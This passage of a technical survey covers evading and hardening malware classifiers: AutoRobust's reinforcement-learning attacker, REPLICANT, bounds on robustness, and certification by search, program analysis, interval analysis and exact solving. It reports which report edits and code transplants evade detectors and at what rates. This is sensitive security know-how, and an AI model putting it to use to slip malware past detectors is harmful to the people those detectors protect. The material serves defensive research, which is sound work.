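Rewarding each fall in the score solves the problem for the toy detector, because every addition lowers the score by 1. AutoRobust's agent gets a reward of this kind, which increases as the classifier's probability for the program's true class falls and its probability for the target class rises. Some versions of the reward also subtract a small amount for each step. Such a reward helps only if the score falls along the way. If four necessary changes don't change the score and only the fifth lowers it, the agent has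 to find all five by blind search.

### Programs, reports and moves

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues collected 26,200 Windows programs. The 8,600 harmless ones came from Chocolatey, a community-maintained software repository, and the 17,600 malicious ones from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. All the malware belonged to three families, Virlock, Vobfus and Shipup. Each program ran for 150 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what the program does. The researchers removed the usual signs of a virtual machine and put ordinary documents on the disk, because some malware hides its malicious behavior when it detects a virtual machine.

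The classifier reads a summary of the sandbox's record, with about 1,000 entries on average. One version, the binary model, separates malware from harmless programs, and another, the multiclass model, distinguishes between malware families.

The agent edits these reports rather than the programs. Changing real programs would have required a new sandbox run after every step, and the researchers estimate that full hardening would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. To keep the edited reports realistic, their software applies every replacement throughout the report, so a file that the program writes and later runs has the same new name in both places. They also modified the sandbox's monitoring component to make such changes while a program was running, and checked a handful of the resulting records by hand. An edited report that no working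 program could produce is not an evasion, so counting it would inflate the ASR. A handful of checks is thin evidence that the edits are realistic, but this matters less for the hardened model, against which the agent had few successes.

Within the capability set, which allows additions everywhere, replacements outside system functions and no removals, the agent makes three choices at each step:

- What to do: add an entry, replace the next entry in a category, or replace the entries that matter most to the classifier's decision, which a separate explanation tool identifies.
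- Where to do it: one of the 13 categories.
- How to make the new text: random characters, an English word, a word from reports of the target class, or a random mixture of these.

An added entry always comes from reports of the target class, and common entries are more likely to be picked. The choices give 3 × 13 × 4 = 156 combinations. Some combinations have the same effect, and the software blocks any that break the rules.

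### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

Hardening alternates between the agent and the classifier. One round goes as follows:

1. A new agent trains against the current classifier. For the binary model this takes between 50,000 and 300,000 steps. Each episode starts from a report that the classifier labels correctly and ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of budget.
2. The altered reports go into a pool, with their original labels. This includes reports that still failed to evade when the budget ran out.
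3. The classifier trains for one epoch, a single pass through training data, on a mixture of original and altered reports.
4. The agent is of no further use, and the next round starts with an untrained one.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran 15 rounds and started each with a new agent, because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained classifier while new ones could still find evasions. An old agent has learned to exploit weaknesses that retraining has since removed, so its failure shows only that those weaknesses are gone.

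*REPLICANT*, a later paper that extends the 15-round method to seven Android detectors, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Attack policies left unchanged after the training period had an average ASR of 0.1% against the hardened detectors, while attackers with full access to those detectors reached 9.9%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the test periods differ, but a defender who tested with the old policies would have seen almost no successful attacks.

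For the same reason, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn against judging a retrained classifier by its accuracy on reports altered by the agent that helped train it. After the last round, they trained a new agent from scratch, for longer than before, and had it attack using reports that neither it nor the classifier had seen. The attack success rate they report comes from this final attack.

### Results at 1,000 and 2,000 changes

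Both budgets allow the adversary many changes. With 1,000, it could add as many entries as an average report contains. For comparison, the researchers also hardened the classifier with gradient-based training, the standard method in image recognition. This method calculates small changes to the feature vector that would raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered vectors.

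| Classifier | Hardening | ASR, 1,000 changes | ASR, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Binary | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Binary | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Multiclass | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

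Before hardening, the agent often needed as few as ten changes to evade the classifier. Gradient-based training hardly helped. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many of the feature vectors the classifier trained on correspond to no possible program, or to changes that no adversary would make. AutoRobust trains only on changes from the capability set, and this did not reduce accuracy on unaltered reports.

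At the larger budget, the paper's table gives a final ASR of 1.6% for the binary model and 0.5% for the multiclass one, although its discussion of the results describes the final ASR as "always 0". Some evasions therefore still worked after 15 rounds of hardening. An attack counts as successful once the probability for the program's true class is 0.5 or less, so the multiclass figures may include malware that was assigned to the wrong family but would not pass as harmless.

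According to the explanation tool, the binary model at first relied heavily on file entries, whose names an adversary can replace at will. Over the rounds, file entries mattered less, and registry keys and system functions mattered more. In the multiclass model, system functions became the most important category. They are the only category in which the capability set doesn't let the adversary replace anything, so the retrained classifier had learned to rely more on evidence that the adversary can't replace.

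### Why zero evasions do not prove robustness

No learned policy π can beat the optimal one, so p ≤ 1 − E[V^π(s₀)]. The measured ASR estimates E[V^π(s₀)]. Apart from sampling error, the ASR is therefore a lower bound on the optimal policy's success rate, and 1 − ASR is an upper bound on p.

For the undefended binary model, an ASR of 73.8% at a budget of 1,000 changes means that p is at most about 0.26, and no better attack could raise that bound. For the hardened model, an ASR of zero at the same budget gives only p ≤ 1, which is true of every classifier. The attack with 2,000 changes has an ASR of 1.6%, which gives a slightly tighter bound of p ≤ 0.984.

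A failed attack is evidence of robustness if the attack would probably have found any evasions that existed. AutoRobust's agent has a good record against the undefended model, but that record is weaker evidence that the agent would find evasions of the hardened model. Fifteen rounds of retraining removed the kind of evasions that such agents find, so any that remain are more likely to be of a kind they miss.

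The distance between the measured ASR and the optimum has two parts:

1 − p = ASR + (E[V^π(s₀)] − ASR) + (E[V*(s₀)] − E[V^π(s₀)]).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which arises because the test covers only some of the starting objects. It can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the test grows. If the agent's true success rate is q, the probability of seeing no evasion in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q of roughly 3/n. The bound is 1.0% after 300 trials with no evasions and 5.8% after 50. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do not state how many programs they used in the final attack, so readers cannot calculate the bound for their result of zero evasions. Programs from the same family may also be very similar, in which case 300 of them provide less information than 300 independent trials.

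The second bracket is the search error, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the optimal one. It is never negative, and testing on more programs does not reduce it. With the toy detector, the agent that never saw an evasion from (6, 0) during practice learned to stop at once, because each addition carried a small penalty. It will fail in all 300 trials. The resulting upper bound of 1% on its success rate is correct, but at T = 10 the best adversary always succeeds with this program.

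The table of results shows some traces of these errors. An adversary with a budget of 2,000 changes can also use any sequence of 1,000 or fewer, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker when the budget rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Yet the ASR against the undefended multiclass model fell from 100% to 99.8%. That difference is tiny and may be due to sampling, but the agent's average result also got worse. The classifier's average probability for the true class at the end of an episode was 0.11 with the smaller budget and 0.25 with the larger one.

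Search error is likely to grow as a classifier hardens, because the agent trains on fewer programs and gets less feedback from each attempt. When evasion takes ten changes, 300,000 training steps can cover thousands of programs. When every attempt fails, each episode uses the whole budget, so the same number of steps covers 300 programs at a budget of 1,000 changes and 150 at a budget of 2,000. Against the hardened binary model at 1,000 changes, the average final probability for the true class was 1.00 after rounding. An agent that learns from falls in this score has very little to learn from when the score hardly moves. The flat score may mean that the classifier's output does not depend on anything this adversary can change, but a classifier with a few isolated weak points could give the agent the same scores.

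### An agent weaker than the adversary in the theorem

Theorem 4.1 concerns the best policy that can use every transformation in the capability set and distinguish all states. AutoRobust's agent can use only some of those transformations and cannot tell some states apart.

The agent's actions are coarser than the declared capabilities allow. It chooses replacement text at random, whereas a real adversary could choose deliberately from about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters alone. It can add only entries that already occur in reports of the target class, although the capability set allows any addition that leaves the malicious function intact. Ordinary replacements work through a category in order, so the agent cannot pick an entry in the middle unless the explanation tool selects it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues considered letting the agent choose individual characters, but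 they found that this would take too much computation because reports average 70,000 characters.

The agent also receives less information than the theorem assumes. The 32 numbers it gets in place of the report leave out the remaining budget and how far replacement has progressed in each category, although both affect what the next action can achieve. Retraining may make this worse, because it teaches the classifier to treat altered and unaltered versions of a program alike. The 32 numbers for the two versions may then become more similar, which would leave the agent with less and less information about what its own changes do.

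If A is the set of actions that the agent actually has, these limits form a chain:

E[V^π] ≤ E[V* with actions A, seeing 32 numbers] ≤ E[V* with actions A] ≤ E[V* with capability set C].

More training can close only the first of these gaps.

Some of these limits may not matter in practice. McFadden and colleagues rebuilt the AutoRobust environment from public data and compared agents that could see the classifier's internal state with agents that could not. Over 20 training runs, access to the internal state did not reliably improve performance. They also found that a policy that picks its actions at random was already a strong attacker. Trained policies could do better, but the available actions accounted for much of the success. The high ASR against an undefended model is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent has learned, which is one more reason not to infer from it that the agent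 would find the rare evasions left in a hardened model.

### What other attackers find

The natural way to check for search error is to attack the same classifier differently. No outside team appears to have published an attack on the hardened antivirus model. McFadden's group, which includes people who worked on AutoRobust, rebuilt the environment but did not attack that model. *REPLICANT* also has authors who worked on AutoRobust, but its experiments are the best available measure of search error because they give different attackers the same capability set.

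In *REPLICANT*, the attacker modifies malware by transplanting code from harmless Android apps, which adds features and removes none. The learned agent trains on a substitute detector. It may then submit each app to the real target up to twenty times, and it receives only a pass or fail result. One target was DRMD, a detector itself trained with reinforcement learning. When the substitute had the same design as DRMD, the agent got 90.2% of the malware past DRMD. The greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the piece of code that seems to help most, reached 25.2%. EvadeDroid, which tries pieces at random and keeps those that lower the score, reached 34.0%, and purely random choices reached 16.8%.

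An evaluator who had only the last three attacks would have put the upper bound on p at 0.66. The learned agent lowers it to about 0.10. All the attacks faced the same detector and used the same list of transformations, so nearly all of this difference is search error in the weaker attacks.

The same thing happens with hardened detectors. The researchers hardened seven detectors for 15 rounds with the learned attacker and, separately, with the greedy one. They then tested every detector against both attackers, giving each attacker full access to the detector's scores.

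| Detector | Attacker used for hardening | ASR of greedy attacker | ASR of learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Greedy | 7.8% | 77.4% |
| DRMD | Greedy | 12.2% | 86.4% |
| Average of seven | Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| HCC (a neural network) | Learned | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| Average of seven | Learned | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, looks well defended when tested with the attacker used to harden it, but the other attacker evades it with three quarters of the malware. Hardening with the learned attacker gives much better protection on average, probably because that attacker tries many different sequences of changes during training, while the greedy method keeps returning to the same few. But it can also leave a classifier vulnerable to the other attacker. For HCC, the learned attacker's 18.2% evasion rate suggests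 a p of up to 0.82, but a simple greedy search lowers that limit to 0.49.

On seven detectors and a broader collection of malware, the extended method left an average of nearly a tenth of the test programs open to its own attacker, compared with AutoRobust's zero. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. AutoRobust had no such drop, but its classifier only had to recognise three malware families in a collection that was two thirds malware. In the Android data, malware made up about a tenth of the apps, and all the test apps were newer than the training data.

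A detector can also look more robust than it is if the attacker trains too little. The researchers counted the distinct evasions that each round of hardening produced, first with a constant amount of attacker training per round and then with an amount that doubled every five rounds. With constant training, the count fell from 15,776 in the first round to 134 in the tenth and 82 in the fifteenth. With increasing training, the count rose from 541 in the tenth round to 3,444 in the eleventh, when the training doubled, even though the detector had been through one more round of hardening. Doubling the training gives the attacker more attempts, but it cannot by itself explain a sixfold rise. The shorter training had missed many evasions that already existed.

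A separate group reported figures much like AutoRobust's. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) hardened random forests against three families of Windows malware, Mokes, Strab and DCRat. They attacked the classifiers with MAB-malware, an existing tool that learns which changes to a program file tend to work. After each attack, they retrained the classifier on the original data and the evasions from all earlier rounds. A single round of retraining often left the classifier vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. Repeated rounds lowered the rate to between 0 and 1.89%, and the remaining evasions took up to a hundred times as many queries.

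Jurečková and colleagues describe this as a test under worst-case conditions, because the attacker has full access to the current classifier. But that access does not make the attacker optimal, and they used the same tool for both hardening and testing. MAB-malware also treats its choices as independent, so it cannot learn that one change works only after another. In *REPLICANT*, an Android version of MAB-malware got 72.4% of the malware past DeepDrebin, a neural-network detector, while the learned policy got 96.5% past it with the same transformations. The tool can therefore miss about a quarter of the malware that another attacker gets through, but we can't tell from this comparison how many evasions it missed on the hardened random forests, because the detectors and platform were different.

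## Proving that no allowed sequence of changes evades the classifier

A learned attacker's success rate bounds V*, the best adversary's chance of evasion, only from below. A guarantee needs a bound from above. If U(s₀) is such a bound for each starting object s₀, then p = 1 − E[V*(s₀)] gives

p ≥ 1 − E[U(s₀)].

### When a function is an upper bound

Take any function U that assigns a number of at least 0 to every state (z, k), where z is the current object and k the number of transformations left. U is an upper bound on V* in every state if it meets two conditions:

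- U(z, k) ≥ 1 whenever z passes the classifier.
- U(z, k) ≥ Σ Pr(z′ | z, t) · U(z′, k − 1) for every flagged z, every k ≥ 1 and every t in C.

We prove U ≥ V* by induction on k, the number of transformations left. When k = 0, V* is 1 for objects that pass, where U is at least 1, and 0 for flagged objects, where U is at least 0. Now suppose that U ≥ V* in all states with k − 1 transformations left. For a flagged object z with k left, V*(z, k) is the largest of the sums Σ Pr(z′ | z, t) · V*(z′, k − 1) over the transformations t. Replacing V* with U cannot lower these sums, and by the second condition U(z, k) is at least as large as each resulting sum.

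Checking these conditions doesn't require finding the best policy, because each comparison involves only one state and its immediate successors. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of the rule for every finite Markov decision process, and this form needs no limit on the number of steps. Lower bounds have no equally simple test. Without a step limit, the constant function 1 always satisfies the Bellman equation, even where evasion is impossible, so a solution to the equation doesn't show that any policy achieves that success rate. The paper's certificates for lower bounds therefore contain a policy, which in evasion is an attack, or enough information to reconstruct one.

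As an example, take the toy detector when each attempt to add a string succeeds with probability 1/2. Let n be the number of additions a program still needs, and let U = 1.5ᵏ / 2ⁿ. At n = 0 the program has evaded, and U is at least 1. An attempt leads to n − 1 or leaves n unchanged, with equal probability, so the average of U afterwards is

1.5ᵏ⁻¹ · (½ · 2 + ½ · 1) / 2ⁿ = 1.5ᵏ / 2ⁿ.

This equals U before the attempt, so the second condition holds too. At T = 5 the bound is 0.949 for the program at (3, 1), which needs 3 additions, and 0.007 for the program at (6, 0), which needs 10. Therefore p ≥ 0.52. The true value is 0.75, so the bound is valid but loose. At T = 10 the formula gives more than 1 for the program at (3, 1), which is uninformative.

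### Closed sets

If every transformation has a single outcome, U needs only the values 0 and 1. Let S be the set of states where U is 0. The two conditions then mean that S contains no evading object and that S is closed under C, which means that every transformation in C takes a state in S to a state in S. If S also contains the starting state, no allowed sequence of changes can leave S, so V* is 0 at the start.

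For the toy detector with reliable additions, let S be the set of states whose score s satisfies s − k ≥ 3. An addition lowers both s and k by 1, so s − k stays the same and S is closed. Every score in S is at least 3, so the detector flags every program in it. The program at (6, 0) has a score of 12 and starts inside S for every budget up to 9. This proves that it cannot evade with 9 additions, without checking individual sequences.

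The reachable set is the smallest set that contains the starting object and is closed under the allowed changes. A larger closed set containing the starting object also proves that evasion is impossible, as long as it contains no evading object. For a monotone classifier, the set of flagged objects works, because an adversary who can only raise feature values never leaves it. For other classifiers, the prover must construct the set, either by listing its members or by describing it.

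### Listing every reachable object

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use a small bot detector to show how many sequences of changes there can be. The detector reads a Twitter account's age and number of replies. The adversary can raise or lower either number by one, so there are four possible changes at each step, and thirty steps allow 4³⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Working through all of them at a nanosecond per step would take 36 years, by the paper's calculation.

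That figure counts sequences of changes, and most of them lead to the same few accounts. If each number can move at most 30 steps either way, it has 61 possible values, and the two together have 61² = 3,721 combinations. A search that skips accounts it has already examined would finish in about four microseconds at the same speed.

Merging repeated states in this way has to account for the remaining budget, because the same object with more transformations left is a different state. A breadth-first search tries all sequences of one transformation, then all sequences of two, and so on, so it first reaches each object with the most budget left and can ignore that object if it reaches it again. When outcomes are random, the evaluator has to use dynamic programming instead, filling in the table of V* backwards from k = 0. The computation then grows with the number of objects, the number of transformations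 and the budget.

Merging shortens the search most when the order of changes doesn't matter. If only the number of uses of each transformation counts, the 11 billion sequences in the earlier example of ten transformations and a budget of ten produce at most 184,756 objects. Even with merging, the search becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features with 61 values each have about 7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, which brings the search time back to 23 years. An adversary who adds 10 entries from a list of 1,000 can choose them in 2.6 × 10²³ ways, even ignoring order.

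### Minimal adversarial cost

Kulynych and colleagues reduce the number of objects to examine by searching in a better order. They represent the adversary's capabilities as a transformation graph. Its nodes are objects the adversary can make, and an edge from x to x′ is a transformation of x into x′. Each edge has a positive cost, which can be a number of changes, an amount of money or anything else that adds up along a path. The minimal adversarial cost c* of a starting object is the lowest total cost of any path from it to an object that evades the classifier.

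An adversary with budget B can evade the classifier exactly when c* ≤ B. Any known evasion gives an upper bound on c*, and a proof that c* > B is a certificate for budget B. If each change uses 1 unit of budget, the toy programs have c* = 3 and c* = 10. These two values determine the whole table of p by budget, since p at budget T is the share of objects with c* > T.

Uniform-cost search always continues from the lowest-cost object it has found but not yet examined. When it first picks an evading object, the cost of reaching that object is c*. A* search instead picks the object with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the object and h, the heuristic, estimates the lowest cost of getting from there to an evasion. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, the first evading object that A* picks also has the lowest cost. Any other path to an evasion must pass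 through an object in the queue whose g + h is at least as high, and the path's real cost cannot be lower than that object's g + h.

The search also produces a certificate before it ends, because the lowest g + h in the queue is always a lower bound on c*. An evaluator who wants to certify a budget B can stop as soon as this bound exceeds B.

To get an admissible heuristic, Kulynych and colleagues drop most of the restrictions on the adversary and let it move to any vector of real numbers. If edge costs are distances between feature vectors, the distance from an example to the decision boundary can't exceed the cost of a real path across it. For a linear score, with cost measured as the total change in all features, this distance is the amount by which the score must fall, divided by the largest weight. The toy program at (6, 0) must lose 9 points to reach the threshold, and the largest weight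 is 2, so h = 4.5. The true cost is 10 because the relaxed adversary can remove suspicious imports and the real one can't. Still, h = 4.5 is enough to certify a budget of 4 without any search.

The experiment used a linear classifier that sorts Twitter accounts into bots and humans with 88% accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges. Each transformation moved a feature up or down by one range, or changed whether the account had used a particular app. For the 41 test accounts that the classifier flagged as bots, A* found that the minimum number of changes needed for evasion averaged 2.2. Making the classifier at least 75% confident that the account was human raised the average to 3.9. The true minimums were up to 26 times the distances in the relaxed space, and up to 486 times for the confident evasions, so the relaxed distance alone would have given a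 much weaker guarantee.

A* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but calculating the heuristic sometimes took so long that uniform-cost search finished sooner. Confident evasions took up to 100 times as long to find. Multiplying the heuristic h by a factor ε > 1 speeds up the search but weakens the proof, because the evasion it finds may cost up to ε times the minimum. Setting ε = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude, but finding an evasion that costs 10 then proves only that none costs less than 2. In this experiment, however, all the ordinary evasions that the faster searches found had minimal cost, and the confident ones cost at most 1.2 times the minimum.

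Kulynych and colleagues also calculated the attack's cost in dollars. Online services then charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and they assumed the adversary could only buy more of these four things. An evasion existed for 70% of the flagged accounts, at an average minimal cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60, and none existed at any price for the other 30%. Uniform-cost search could establish this because four features in 20 ranges give at most 160,000 combinations, few enough to check them all. In the terms of Theorem 4.1, the classifier has p = 0.30 against this adversary with an unlimited budget, averaged over a small sample.

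The method depends on an admissible heuristic that takes little computation, which is available for linear models. For neural networks and other non-linear models, finding a lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires a separate, computationally intensive verification, and A* uses such a bound at every object it examines. Kulynych and colleagues tried replacing the non-linear model with a linear approximation around each point. The approximation can overestimate the distance, which removes the guarantee, and it reduced running time only when they also raised ε above 2.

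### Describing a set instead of listing it

An analyst can calculate with ranges instead of listing every case. From (6, 0), an adversary with five additions can set b to any value from 0 to 5. The score 2a − b therefore lies between 7 and 12, so the detector flags every reachable program. The calculation takes the same time whether the budget is five additions or five million.

The ranges usually include combinations that the adversary cannot produce, so the method is called over-approximation. Suppose there were two kinds of harmless string, each lowering the score by 1, and the adversary could still add only five strings in total. A separate range from 0 to 5 for each kind allows the score to fall from 12 to 2, which is low enough to evade the classifier, even though five additions can only lower it to 7. The analysis therefore fails to certify a program that is robust. It never certifies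 a vulnerable program, because the ranges include every program the adversary can produce.

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) avoids much of this loss by tracking the shared budget. It writes the capability set as rules, each with a condition, a feature it changes, a range for the change and a cost. In the paper's example, one rule lowers the first feature by up to 1 at a cost of 5, another raises the second feature by up to 1 at a cost of 4, and the budget is 10. The paper's tool, TreeCert, treats the adversary as a computer program and derives inequalities that hold regardless of the order in which the rules are applied. If r₁ and r₂ count the uses of the two rules, then 5r₁ + 4r₂ ≤ 10, the first feature has fallen by at most r₁, and the second has risen by at most r₂. These inequalities describe a closed set,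 and TreeCert checks which leaves of the decision tree that set can reach.

An evaluation on data about incomes, house prices and wines compared TreeCert with a method that lists a sufficient selection of attacks one by one. On the income data, the listing method's running time tripled with every increase of 20 in the adversary's budget, and exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert always finished within an hour. Its upper bound on the error rate under attack was at most 0.02 too high where the exact answer was available. For wine at the largest budget, the adversary could force an error rate of 0.38, and TreeCert's bound was 0.40. These results are for single decision trees, and extending TreeCert to ensembles of many trees, which most detectors of this kind use, was left for later work.

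### PDF classifiers with verified properties

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, applied over-approximation to neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. A PDF file has the structure of a tree, with up to 42 kinds of subtree directly under its root in their data, such as the pages or the metadata. The classifier reads 3,514 ones and zeros that record which paths occur in the tree. Chen and colleagues measure the adversary's budget in subtrees, with no limit on the number of changes inside each one. Their properties require that a malicious file stay flagged after any of the following:

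- A: deletions within any one subtree.
- B: insertions within any one subtree.
- C: deletions within any two subtrees.
- D: insertions within any 41 subtrees.
- E: insertions within all 42 subtrees.

Even property B covers a huge number of variants, since the pages subtree alone has 1,195 features and so 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. To verify the property for one file, the analysis lets every feature of one subtree range from 0 to 1, fixes all the others, and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. It repeats this for each of the other 41 subtrees. Plain ranges quickly become too wide because they don't account for the fact that two neurons may depend on the same input. Chen and colleagues therefore use symbolic interval analysis, which carries formulas in the input features through the network and approximates only where a neuron's response is not linear.

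Training also uses the analysis, minimising both the ordinary error and the worst error that the analysis cannot rule out for each altered file. The table gives the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which the analysis proved each property, and the share of harmless files flagged as malicious.

| Training | False alarms | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
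| Retraining on altered files, A and B | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified training, A and B | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified training, A, B and E | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.96% | 88.99% |

The networks with guarantees raise more false alarms. Among a million harmless files, the ordinary network would flag 700, the network trained for A and B would flag 5,600, and the one trained for A, B and E would flag 18,900. Harmless files far outnumber malicious ones in most places where a scanner runs, so this increase matters more than one would guess from the small percentages.

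A zero in the table can mean that the network is weak or that the analysis is too coarse, and Chen and colleagues ran an attack that helps distinguish the two. It follows the gradient of the network's output and stays within the limits of each property. Under property B, the attack evaded the ordinary network with every file, so the zero there reflects a real weakness, at least in terms of feature vectors. Against the retrained network, it failed on 84.6% of the files, so that network's true robustness under property B lies between 0 and 84.6%, a range too wide to tell us much. The corresponding range for the network with verified training for A and B is 91.86% to 99.97%, so training for a provable property makes the network easier to analyse as well as harder to attack.

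The same attack also shows why the upper end of such a range is unreliable. It failed on 94.7% of files under property E, even though it succeeded on 15.4% under property B and E allows every insertion that B allows.

Verified training for properties A and B took 84 minutes on a small network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, compared with less than one minute for ordinary training. The method is also limited by how quickly the number of sets grows with the number of subtrees. Covering insertions in any one subtree requires 42 sets per file, in any two 861, and in any 21 about 5.4 × 10¹¹. Property E covers all of these with one set but causes more false alarms. Among recent successors, *NNV3* (2026), a general tool for verifying neural networks, includes a benchmark for malware classifiers with changes such as appended harmless bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses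 a statistical method that takes a vote over the classifier's outputs on 50 noisy copies of each feature vector.

### Exact solving for tree ensembles

Many malware detectors are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the ensemble adds up these numbers. The sum depends only on the results of the comparisons, so the infinitely many possible feature vectors fall into finitely many groups, each with a single sum. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) use this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* to find the closest evading vector exactly.

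For an ensemble of decision trees, the search for an evading object can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in the trees gets a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the object ends there. Constraints keep the test results consistent, so that a feature below 3 is also below 5. They also choose the leaf in each tree that matches the results, and require the sum of the chosen leaves' values to be on the evading side of the threshold. The solver then minimises the distance from the original object. Further constraints can exclude impossible objects, for instance when exactly one of several features must be present. If the adversary can only add content, a constraint prevents any feature from changing from 1 to 0.

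*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves no solution exists, there is no evading vector. Given enough time, exact solving decides every object, whereas over-approximation can leave some undecided.

Proving that no allowed sequence of changes evades a classifier may take a great deal of time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has any input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each true if at least one of three conditions holds. It turns each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. A single false clause makes the total negative, so a positive score exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Deciding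 whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

Ordinary ensembles were easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten twos from sixes and solved the problem exactly for 100 images, with ensembles of up to 1,000 trees. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models and the easiest to evade. The researchers then hardened the 1,000-tree model by training it on more than 11 million altered images. This made the model harder to evade, but it also made the optimal evasions harder to compute. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core processor, so the researchers used the best evasion found within an hour, which demonstrates an attack but does not certify robustness.

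Later methods give up exactness to save time. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) groups the trees, finds the possible combinations of leaves within each group, and adds up the worst cases to get a lower bound on the size of the smallest evading change. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) searches with an admissible heuristic, as A* does, and gives upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's output whenever the user stops it. Exact verification remains practical for moderately sized models. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), it took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors.

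### Errors in the software that makes the proof

A certificate can also be wrong because of how it was computed. Chatterjee and colleagues list ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party solvers as sources of error. Rounding is a particular problem for these upper bounds. If a computer stores U(z, k) slightly too low, the stored value may fall below the average over the successors and so violate the second condition. In their experiments, ordinary rounding usually had this effect. They therefore store the final values as exact fractions and check the conditions with a separate small program, whose correctness they proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The check covers all states at once, which suits a p averaged over many starting objects. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares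 these certificates with an alternative, Farkas certificates, which cover only the initial state and one fixed bound.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes soundness errors in both the design and the code of earlier neural network certifiers. A certifier with such an error can certify an object that has a variant that evades the classifier, and an evaluator who sees only the share of objects certified can't tell that this has happened.

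## Classifiers whose score no allowed change can lower

Verifying a finished classifier can take hours and still leave some objects undecided. A designer can instead build the classifier so that no change allowed to the adversary can lower its score. The proof of robustness then takes a few lines and covers any number of these changes.

The argument uses the relation P ≼ P′ from the first section, which means that the transformations in C can turn P into P′ in any number of steps. Suppose that no transformation in C lowers any feature value. Then P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every coordinate. Suppose also that the classifier is monotone, so its score never falls when a feature value rises. If it flags P, then

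f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ,

so it flags P′ too. This is Proposition 1 of Gimenez and colleagues. The number of steps appears nowhere in it, so the guarantee holds for an unlimited budget. An analyst only has to check each transformation once, because a sequence of steps that never lower a feature cannot lower it either. Many pairs of programs are unrelated under ≼, since the adversary can't turn either one into the other, and the classifier remains free to treat those differently.

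In the toy detector, adding a harmless string raises b and leaves a unchanged, so the feature mapping meets the first condition. The score 2a − b fails the second because it falls as b rises. A monotone replacement ignores b and flags a program when a is at least 2. The programs at (3, 1) and (6, 0) then stay flagged however many strings the adversary adds, so p is 1 at every budget, whereas the original detector had p = 0 from T = 10 onwards. This guarantee would not hold against an adversary who could also remove imports.

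The original detector flags a program at (2, 0), which the adversary can turn into (2, b) for any b. A robust detector that flags (2, 0) must also flag all of these, including a harmless program with two suspicious imports and fifty harmless strings, which the original passes with a score of −46. The rule a ≥ 2 flags exactly the programs that the original flags and those the adversary can make from them. It catches all the malware that the original caught, and its only drawback is more false alarms. A threshold of 3 would avoid some of these false alarms but would miss malware at (2, 0).

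### Features that move in one direction

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach to malware detection. It gives digital signatures as one example. Anyone can strip a signature from a program, but a malware author is very unlikely to get Microsoft to sign malware. A feature that is 1 when a program lacks a trusted company's signature and 0 when it has one is therefore easy to raise and hard to lower.

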